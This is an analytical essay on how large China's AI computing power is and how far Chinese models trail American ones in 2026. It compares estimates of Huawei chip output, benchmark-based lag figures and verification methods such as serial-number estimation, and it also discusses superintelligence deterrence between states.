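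All of these numbers are small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, only about four times as many as Huawei, but Nvidia's are so much more powerful that they amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's on SemiAnalysis's forecast, just under 4 per cent on Epoch AI's, and up to 10 per cent on the White House officials'.

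Comparing specifications probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its specifications imply 77 per cent. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

### How the estimates entered the H200 decision

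In December 2025, the White House decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) bases its account of the discussions on one unnamed person familiar with them. According to that person, officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the market and overwhelming Huawei, and the belief that Huawei could soon make a few million chips a year added urgency. Officials hoped that Chinese developers would build on American technology if they could buy it, while American customers kept a lead of about 18 months in the chips available to them. Bloomberg also reported that the government would take a 25 per cent surcharge on sales.

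How much the sales would help China depends on which estimate is right. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s in 2026. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so this would add 3 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei could supply 2.3 million itself, the imports would a little more than double China's new computing power for the year. Under Epoch AI's forecast they would more than quadruple it, and under SemiAnalysis's they would multiply it by about 15. An official who believed the highest estimate, 2.3 million, had reason to think that refusing the sales would achieve little.

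Moolenaar mainly objected that the officials had compared single systems. He argued that total computing power mattered most and that China remained far behind by that measure. He asked the Commerce Department to brief his committee by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision. Every estimate in the table supports his argument, although the one the White House reportedly used supports it least.

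Huge sales did not follow, at least at first. Within days, David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). At a congressional hearing on 14 July 2026, Kessler confirmed that Chinese companies had bought some H200s. He spoke of "very few shipments" and gave no number, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler asked for $301 million to enforce export controls, up from $122 million, but gave no new figure for Huawei's output.

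### How much computing power does China have in total?

Huawei's output is only part of what Chinese companies can use. Aqib Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk also includes chips from other Chinese makers, chips bought legally abroad, smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies use remotely.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
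| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Machines abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs, within rounding, from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That is too wide for a 90 per cent range if the errors are unrelated, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low, or far too high, at once. Combining them on that assumption gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range would be reasonable if one mistake, such as a general failure to detect hidden purchases, affected several of the estimates.

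The smuggling estimate is especially fragile. Zakaria ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random many times, and got a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. A single criminal case then raised the median by 30 per cent, to 312,000, after news broke that executives of the server company Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Remote use is the largest item and the hardest to observe, because cloud companies don't reveal how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. On Zakaria's figures, it adds 56 per cent to the computing power inside China. King (2026) similarly argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60 per cent. Zakaria thinks connection delays probably prevent Chinese laboratories from using distant machines for large training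 runs. A reader objected that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

A day after Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published a second one by Nick Corvino, who worked from demand. He estimated that serving China's AI users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Since he thinks chips assigned to this work are busy only 55 per cent of the time, it requires about 431,000. Training requires another 128,000, bringing the total to about 558,000. He then assumed that only a fifth of all the AI chips China has bought are working at any time, with the rest in transit, in reserve or between jobs, so he put China's total purchases at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s.

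Both men were struck that they had independently reached the same number. But Corvino's total depends mostly on his assumption that 20 per cent of the chips were working, which he calls a central estimate based on conversations and the range others propose. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million. The two totals also don't seem to cover the same chips. Corvino describes his as the chips China has purchased, but more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total belong to someone else or are in other countries. Without those, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million. To match it, Corvino would have to assume that 31 per cent of the chips were working, which is just outside his own range.

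Another reader pointed Zakaria to an official Chinese total. A government speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. An H100 can do 1.979 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, or 0.989 with more precise 16-bit numbers. The official total is therefore equivalent to about 800,000 H100s if it refers to 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if 16-bit.

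The first conversion would put Beijing's figure at 800,000, less than half of Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips outside the remote category. The second would put it close to Zakaria's figure, and adding any smuggled chips the government missed would bring it closer still, since their owners have little reason to report them. An analyst who saw only the 800,000 might conclude that Beijing was hiding its strength, even though the whole difference could come from how many digits each calculation used.

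The same problem affects comparisons with the United States. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If everything outside China's share were American, the American lead would be about six to one counting all the compute China can use, ten to one excluding the machines it uses remotely, and 21 to one counting only Chinese-made chips. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16 to one, which falls within that range.

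### What did DeepSeek's training run cost?

The same difficulty arises with a dollar figure, DeepSeek's famous $6 million training cost. The company reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Corvino suspects that Chinese laboratories under-report such figures to look efficient and to avoid scrutiny over their chips, so he multiplies the hours by 1.5, which raises the cost to only $8.4 million.

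That pays for one run, which a laboratory would need about 1,900 chips to finish in two months. At, say, $30,000 each, buying those chips would cost $57 million, not counting buildings or staff. If the laboratory owned ten times as many chips in total, to cover experiments, failed attempts and serving users, its hardware would have cost $570 million. These prices and quantities are invented, but they show how a company could truthfully give a figure for one run that is a hundredth of a rival's equally accurate estimate of what all the company's hardware cost.

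Corvino's figures suggest that a single finished run is a small part of the work. He puts all AI training in China at about 298 million H100-hours a year, and DeepSeek's run would be 1.4 per cent of that, even after he raises the figure for it by half. A rival can therefore make DeepSeek look less efficient by citing DeepSeek's hardware spending, without inflating the figure. The midpoint between $6 million and $570 million is $288 million, which is neither the cost of the run nor the cost of the machines.

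## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the answers differ?

Chinese laboratories publish the weights of most of their best models, so outsiders can test those models directly. Even so, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about two months to a year, and some of the widest disagreements are about a single model.

### How test scores become months

To calculate a lag, an analyst scores the models, finds the first American model that did as well as the Chinese one, and counts the time between their release dates. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, a lag of about eight and a half months.

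Epoch AI does this calculation for every day since 2023, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and measures the time since the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months, but it grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model and drops when one appears. It had reached 14 months when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. It later fell as low as four months, but by late December 2025 it was back above eight because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

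The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. That score was below that of OpenAI's o3, which was then seven and a half months old. A score at the bottom of the interval would also have put it behind OpenAI's o1, which was nearly a year old, while a score at the top would have matched xAI's Grok 4, which was less than five months old. The uncertainty in this one model's score therefore changes the estimated lag by about half a year, before allowing for any error in the American scores.

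Converting points into months also causes confusion. For open-weight models in early 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points. But it also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which eight points would take almost seven months. Both results can be correct because progress comes in jumps, and a big release widens the gap in points before it lengthens the lag in months.

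### What CAISI's scale means

CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model *i* has ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then *e*^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*). A given advantage in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and reports ability on a scale where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten.

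In May 2026 CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). The table converts those odds into success rates.

| V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's predicted success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
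| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The same difference in ability looks large on a hard test and small on an easy one. Real scores show a similar pattern. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), scored 81 to Opus 4.8's 85 on tasks in a computer terminal, but 13 to 26 on long programming projects. A headline writer could truthfully say that the Chinese model was 5 or 50 per cent behind.

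CAISI's method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, and V4 Pro fits that assumption badly. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, and lost on the other five. If Opus 4.6 were simply the stronger model, it should have won every test, apart from noise.

The overall result therefore depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and divided each field's weight equally among its tests. Abstract reasoning had only one of the nine tests CAISI listed for V4 Pro, so that test counted three times as much as each mathematics test. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on the abstract reasoning test, and Opus 4.6 scored 63. An analyst interested mainly in mathematics would have found almost no lag.

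### The developers' claims and CAISI's findings

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and close to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The table converts these comparisons, and the earlier ones for V4 Pro, into months.

| Model | Source of the comparison | Comparable American model | Lag |
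|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI read them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

Z.ai's claim implies a lag of under four months, because Opus 4.7 came out after Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. The claim was about standard coding tests "under similar token consumption" (tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes), so it doesn't directly contradict CAISI's overall figure of six months. The two do disagree about coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs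 in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, about the same as V4 Pro's 44, while Opus 4.6 scored 60.

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight and a half months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but that doesn't establish that China gained two and a half months on the United States in eight weeks. The models come from different companies, and the July results don't include a test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. CAISI didn't give a lag in months when it evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. It placed that model, released in November 2025, below Anthropic's Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks, though Opus 4 was more than five months old by then.

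Moonshot released its next big model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 significantly weaker than the latest leading models but stronger than GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

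The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks. The simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. An analyst who counts a single success would therefore estimate a shorter lag on this test than one who requires reliable success.

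### Estimates from bodies with less at stake

Other estimates come from bodies that neither sell the models nor set American export policy, though they have funders, clients and causes of their own. Their estimates for cyber tasks mostly agree. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models and said the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

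AISI has some interest in reporting a short lag. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported AISI's warning that cyber defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, and a shorter lag strengthens that warning. But CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 on cyber is at the low end of AISI's range, so there is little sign that AISI shortened the gap to support its case.

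Estimates of general ability are further apart. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* used the index of Artificial Analysis, a research firm that ranks models, and found that a Western model had reached GLM-5.2's level about four months earlier. The article also cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found before GLM-5.2 came out that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

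GLM-5.2's results on individual tests varied even more. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a set of common-sense trick questions. Yet it beat GPT-5.5, which was only two months old, on a new Artificial Analysis exam in office work. GLM-5.2 could not have trained on that exam, because Artificial Analysis published it after the model's release.

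Stanford reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, but converting that into a lag requires knowing how fast the top score was rising. At 1 per cent a month the lag would be less than three months, and at 0.3 per cent a month it would be nine. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Stanford described the gap as "effectively closed". That description fits the scores, but the lag could still be several months.

By the end of 2026, Chinese models seemed to have fallen further behind. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63, a gap of 5 per cent. By late November, the gap had grown to 28 per cent, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 65.

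But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 and Kimi K3's earlier 60 aren't on the same scale. Tom's Hardware attributed part of the wider gap to added tests, including Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. But Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists Omniscience among the tests already in the August version of the index, so that test can't explain the change unless it was given more weight or made harder. Scoring the August models on the new version and comparing them again would show how much of the wider gap is real.

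Subtracting dates made the gap look much less dramatic. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. This estimate and the 28 per cent figure can both be right if American models improved very quickly that autumn.

Tom's Hardware also misapplied Epoch AI's reading of GLM-5.3 by presenting a result on cyber tasks alone as a gap "in intelligence". *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The figure of up to nine months in the Tom's Hardware article was a projection of how large the gap might become if American companies stopped Chinese ones from training on their models' outputs. It started from an estimate of three to six months that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser,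 had published in September.

### How a party's interest can enter a test

Testing a model leaves less room for exaggeration than guessing a factory's output, but the tester still chooses the tests, the settings and the comparison models. A party can skew the result through any of these choices without reporting a false score.

V4 Pro was roughly level with the best American models on the tests DeepSeek reported, but not on those CAISI added. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance, which rules out dropping those where V4 Pro did well. The set could still have been likely to favour American models from the start, since CAISI already knew from Kimi K2 Thinking that Chinese models were weaker on cyber and software tasks. But a government has good reason to measure those skills, so the choice of tests isn't evidence of bad faith.

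Both sides have an interest in what the estimates show. High scores help Chinese labs raise capital and directly affect the share prices of those that are listed, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, which adds that a remarkable number of labs routinely tune their models to benchmarks. Many companies buy training data aimed at tests where they are behind. On the American side, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

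Critics of the V4 Pro evaluation focused on CAISI's private tests. An article on the Russian site takoekino.pro, *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), objected that nobody could reproduce the result, because two of the nine tests were closed and the gap was widest on those two. The complaint that the tests were closed is fair, because an outsider who suspects that PortBench contains badly made tasks, or tasks that happen to suit American models, cannot check.

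The second half is partly mistaken. The article cites CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, as an example of a closed test, but CAISI describes it as public. V4 Pro scored about 32 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent, a wider gap than on either private test. V4 Pro's score is an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles. The critics also objected that CAISI had filtered the American models by price until only GPT-5.4 mini was left. That filter affected the cost comparison but not the eight-month estimate.

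The case for private tests is that public questions and answers circulate on the internet and can end up in a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories appear to teach to the test, possibly without meaning to. If so, public tests understate Chinese models' lag by four months, the extra lag he found on private tests.

Another possible cause of those four months is that private tests often require different skills from public ones, such as careful reading or long stretches of independent work, and Chinese models may be worse at them. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to write new questions of exactly the same kind as those in an old public test and see whether Chinese scores fell further than American ones. The office-work exam came closest to this, because its questions were new, and GLM-5.2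 did well. One exam can't overturn Ihle's pattern, but the result suggests that memorised answers don't fully explain it.

A test's settings can affect scores as much as its questions do. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Using the prompt is modest evidence of CAISI's fairness, because a tester who wanted the Chinese model to look worse could have left it out and few readers would have noticed. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but ordinary customers can't use those versions.

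The effect of token budgets, which limit how much text a model may process, is harder to judge. CAISI gave each model the same budget on a given task. Hindustan Times cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival to reach much the same result. An equal budget could stop such a model before it finished. Budgets affect American models too. Lyptus Research found that raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handle hacking tasks that take an expert about ten and a half hours, up from about three. Nobody has published a V4 Pro result with a larger budget on CAISI's tests, so the effect on its lag is unknown.

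An evaluator may get different results for the same model on the same test, even when it has no reason to change its answer. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a cyber test. In its joint report with AISI about two weeks later, the score was 24 per cent.

The estimated lag depends most directly on which American model is used for comparison. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi conceded that GLM-5.2 could be placed four to seven months behind, but only by counting from public release dates and ignoring Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos therefore increases the estimated lag, even though the evidence about Chinese models is unchanged.

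### What open weights reveal and what they leave out

Because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, CAISI could run the model on its own servers, and it reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests. Z.ai could likewise run CTF-Archive and publish the result. If either party reported a score far from the truth on a public test, the other could easily embarrass it by rerunning the test. The remaining dispute is over which tests matter and how to run them, and readers can examine those arguments without guessing anyone's motives.

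The check works less well on the American side of the comparison. Outsiders can use the leading American models only through their makers' services and can't get the safeguard-free versions that CAISI tested. Open weights can also arrive late. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, so in August outside testers had to rely on Z.ai's service.

For published models, the 2026 estimates of the overall gap range from about two months, on DeepSeek's choice of tests, to eight and a half, on CAISI's. This is a reasonable bracket for average performance across a broad mixture of tasks, because DeepSeek had a reason to choose flattering tests, CAISI used several unflattering ones, and most estimates from parties with less at stake fall in between. The upper end is weaker than the lower, since Ihle's private tests gave eight to ten months. CAISI's figure is therefore not a safe maximum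 for a reader who trusts only private tests. The range is also a poor guide to any particular skill, since GLM-5.2 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on one test and a year behind on another.

It does not bound the lag between the two countries' programmes, because both have models that they haven't released. If American laboratories reach a given level *a* months before they release a model that good, and Chinese laboratories reach it *c* months before they do,

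programme lag = published lag + *a* − *c*

These delays can last months. Epoch AI's data give 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3, but the version that Epoch AI scored was released almost four months later, on 16 April 2025. OpenAI may have improved the model in the meantime. If each side's delay could be anything from zero to four months, a published lag of 2 to 8.5 months would be consistent with anything from a Chinese lead of two months to a programme lag of 12.5 months.

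American companies probably wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models, because they keep some strong models for selected customers. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes a late-2026 test of simulated network attacks in which the best performer was OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners could use. Daybreak completed 81 per cent of the tasks, and DeepSeek's open model completed 73 per cent. Chinese laboratories that need high scores to raise money have a reason to release their best work quickly. If so, the gap between the two countries' programmes is wider than the gap between their published models. But this inference is based on the laboratories' motives, and it would fail for a Chinese model that a laboratory built for the state and never meant to sell.

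Military use is even further from what these tests measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China's lag at three to 12 months in a report summarized in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The think tank judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment. The test scores in the Chinese summary come from a programming benchmark, which is weak evidence of how well a model can plan an operation. The Chinese editors, who have an interest of their own, told readers that the report was American speculation, not objective fact.

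In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee published a joint report that credits Chinese models with "near-frontier performance". It has one annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another that is classified. Sceptics can use open weights to check the performance claim within days, but the weights can't show which models the Chinese military uses or how well it uses them.

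## How can a wide range be narrowed, and what can be decided if it cannot?

An analyst who trusts neither party can look for evidence that wasn't produced to impress outsiders. In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began studying serial numbers from captured German tyres, and later from tanks, guns and rockets. German factories needed accurate numbers on their products to trace faults and supply the right spare parts.

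### How four serial numbers can give a total

Statisticians now call this the German tank problem. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures some of them at random. If the army has *k* tanks and the highest number on them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is

*m*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1

If the captured tanks are numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, the estimate is 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74. The 56 uncaptured tanks with numbers below 60 fall into four gaps, one before each captured tank, so the average gap is 14. The gap above the highest number is probably about the same size, which gives 60 + 14 = 74.

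The same four numbers also put bounds on the total. The factory must have made at least 60 tanks. If it had made more than 125, the chance of capturing four tanks all numbered 60 or lower would be less than 5 per cent. A 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 60 to 125. With ten captured tanks and the same highest number, it would run from 60 to 79. Unlike a range between two parties' claims, an interval calculated this way has a known chance of containing the true total, provided the numbering has no breaks and the sample is random.

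*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared the wartime estimates with German ministry records. The last column gives the combined view of American and British intelligence agencies in August 1942.

| Tanks per month | True output, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Agencies' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
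| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The agencies' figures were between four and a half and eight times too high. Ruggles and Brodie blame a "myth of German invincibility" that Nazi propagandists had built on the quick victories in Poland and France. As with Soviet missiles later, one side's boasting and the other side's fear both pushed estimates up. The agencies did no better with tyres, putting German production at 900,000 to 1.2 million a month. The serial numbers indicated 175,500, and the true figure was about 186,100.

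The method had its own failures. The Germans assigned tank numbers in blocks of 100 and often didn't use the last ones, so the analysts had to estimate how many numbers had been skipped. Collectors in the field neglected assault guns in favour of tanks, and the estimates of assault-gun production for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 per cent too low. The first report on V-2 rockets missed about 1,200 of them because the early test models had a separate series of numbers.

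The failure most similar to the dispute over AI chips was an estimate of V-1 flying bomb production. The analysts counted the bomb's components and estimated that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably built no more than 6,000, because the factories lacked sheet metal for the final assembly. An analyst who counts Huawei's dies but ignores its shortage of memory would overestimate its output of AI chips in the same way.

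A similar count of AI chips would need consecutive serial numbers and a representative sample. A chipmaker can prevent the count by printing random serial numbers, and the chips that outsiders get from resellers or seized shipments may not be typical.

### Physical and documentary traces of an AI programme

Other evidence can set an upper or lower limit, but each kind limits a different quantity, and a determined government or company can make it unreliable.

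| Evidence | Quantity it bounds | From which side | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Number of large data centres | Below, since some sites may escape notice | Small or underground sites; empty buildings that look like data centres |
| Electricity supply | Chips that a known site can run | Above | Generators that the analyst has missed |
| Customs records | Imported chips and chipmaking machines | Below | False labels; shipments through third countries |
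| Procurement records | Equipment that public bodies have bought | Below, once someone confirms delivery | Secret contracts; private intermediaries |
| Audited accounts and share prospectuses | Computing that one company has paid for | Above | Machines supplied free by a partner or the state; vague cost headings |

Electricity supply gives the firmest upper limit. If a data centre has 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, the site can't run more than about 71,000 chips. It may run far fewer, because some of the power may go to ordinary computing. The limit on computing power also depends on the type of chip. If the site's chips do half as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's H100, 100 megawatts supports the equivalent of only about 36,000 H100s.

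Readings of the power a site actually draws would be even more useful. Nick Corvino's count for ChinaTalk depended on his guess that a fifth of China's AI chips were working at any time. Readings from a few dozen typical sites would show whether that guess was reasonable. Satellites could supply some of this evidence by measuring waste heat, although heat doesn't show what a machine is calculating.

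Customs records can sometimes provide an upper limit as well. If a country can't make the machines that chip factories need, the number it has imported limits how many wafers it can process. The limit no longer holds once the country learns to make the machines or smuggles some in. Comparing the exporting country's records with the importing country's can expose a false label, but not if both sides of the transaction used it.

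Prospectuses are useful because companies have legal reasons not to lie in them. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and directors there can face civil and criminal penalties for untrue statements in a prospectus. Suppose a hypothetical AI company reports spending $200 million on rented computing. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 100 million chip-hours, or about 11,400 chips running all year. For a safe upper limit, the analyst should use the lowest plausible price, since at $1 per chip-hour the same spending would rent twice as many chips.

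Even with the penalties, some sentences in a prospectus are less informative than others. A warning that a chip shortage could harm the business protects the directors if one occurs, so companies include it whether or not they expect a shortage. The rules also protect investors, not foreign analysts, and a company may be able to comply without disclosing where its chips came from. Huawei, the most important chipmaker in this dispute, has no share prospectus.

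Cloud companies have records of the machines they rent to Chinese companies abroad, the largest item in ChinaTalk's other count. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If enforcement makes cloud companies identify their customers more carefully, these records could provide a lower bound on remote use, since customers that rent through shell companies would still go uncounted.

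### Can outsiders observe an advanced AI programme at all?

Even a perfect count of chips and data centres would not show how advanced the models running on them are. This matters most for proposals that require states to act on what they see. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The expectation of sabotage would deter both the United States and China from trying.

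AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the two countries can't observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress if the decisive advance is a better algorithm. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence services can detect it, and they would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. A rival may also mistake monitoring for an attempt to steal technology, so spying could provoke a conflict. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to make its programme look weaker than it is, as in Slantchev's model.

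The commentary's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Their surprise shows that they failed to foresee a strong model from a company with less hardware than its American rivals. But the example is weaker evidence that a state could hide superintelligence, since DeepSeek published the model and anyone could then test it.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the replies and the objections to them. China will watch American AI closely, and American laboratories' security is probably too weak to stop it. Even very rapid progress would probably take months or years, long enough to notice. Computing power is also concentrated in fairly few places. The objections are that a state could move its work underground, spread training across many sites, or expand in steps so small that no single one seemed worth attacking.

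Delaney also points out that a state can observe a programme correctly and still misunderstand it. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might have accurate information about an American laboratory and not see the laboratory as a threat. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage, or fear of it, delays American AI by at least six months, though that figure also depends on how willing each side is to risk a war.

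These replies mostly concern how well China can see the American programme, because Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead. AI Frontiers agrees that China has the easier task, since American laboratories are less secure and American society is more open. The replies therefore do little to show that Washington could see a hidden Chinese programme.

If superintelligence would require enormous data centres, outsiders could probably detect the construction, although they might mistake a data centre built for ordinary online services for a dangerous project. If a better algorithm were enough, they might see nothing unusual. The two sides in this debate partly disagree about how AI will advance, and better satellites won't resolve that disagreement.

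### Declarations, inspections and the US–China dialogue

A state can also make itself easier to observe. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even want laboratories to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing. Less drastically, a government could declare its chips and let inspectors check the declaration.

Suppose a government declares the number of chips at each of 100 data centres and understates it at ten of them. Inspectors who visit 20 of the sites at random have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. But they won't find a data centre that isn't on the list, however many of the declared ones they visit.

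Serial numbers could help estimate how many chips are undeclared. If the government lists the numbers of 400,000 chips, and outsiders find that only 160 of 200 chips they obtained independently are on the list, then the list probably covers about 80 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 500,000. As with the tanks, the sample has to be typical.

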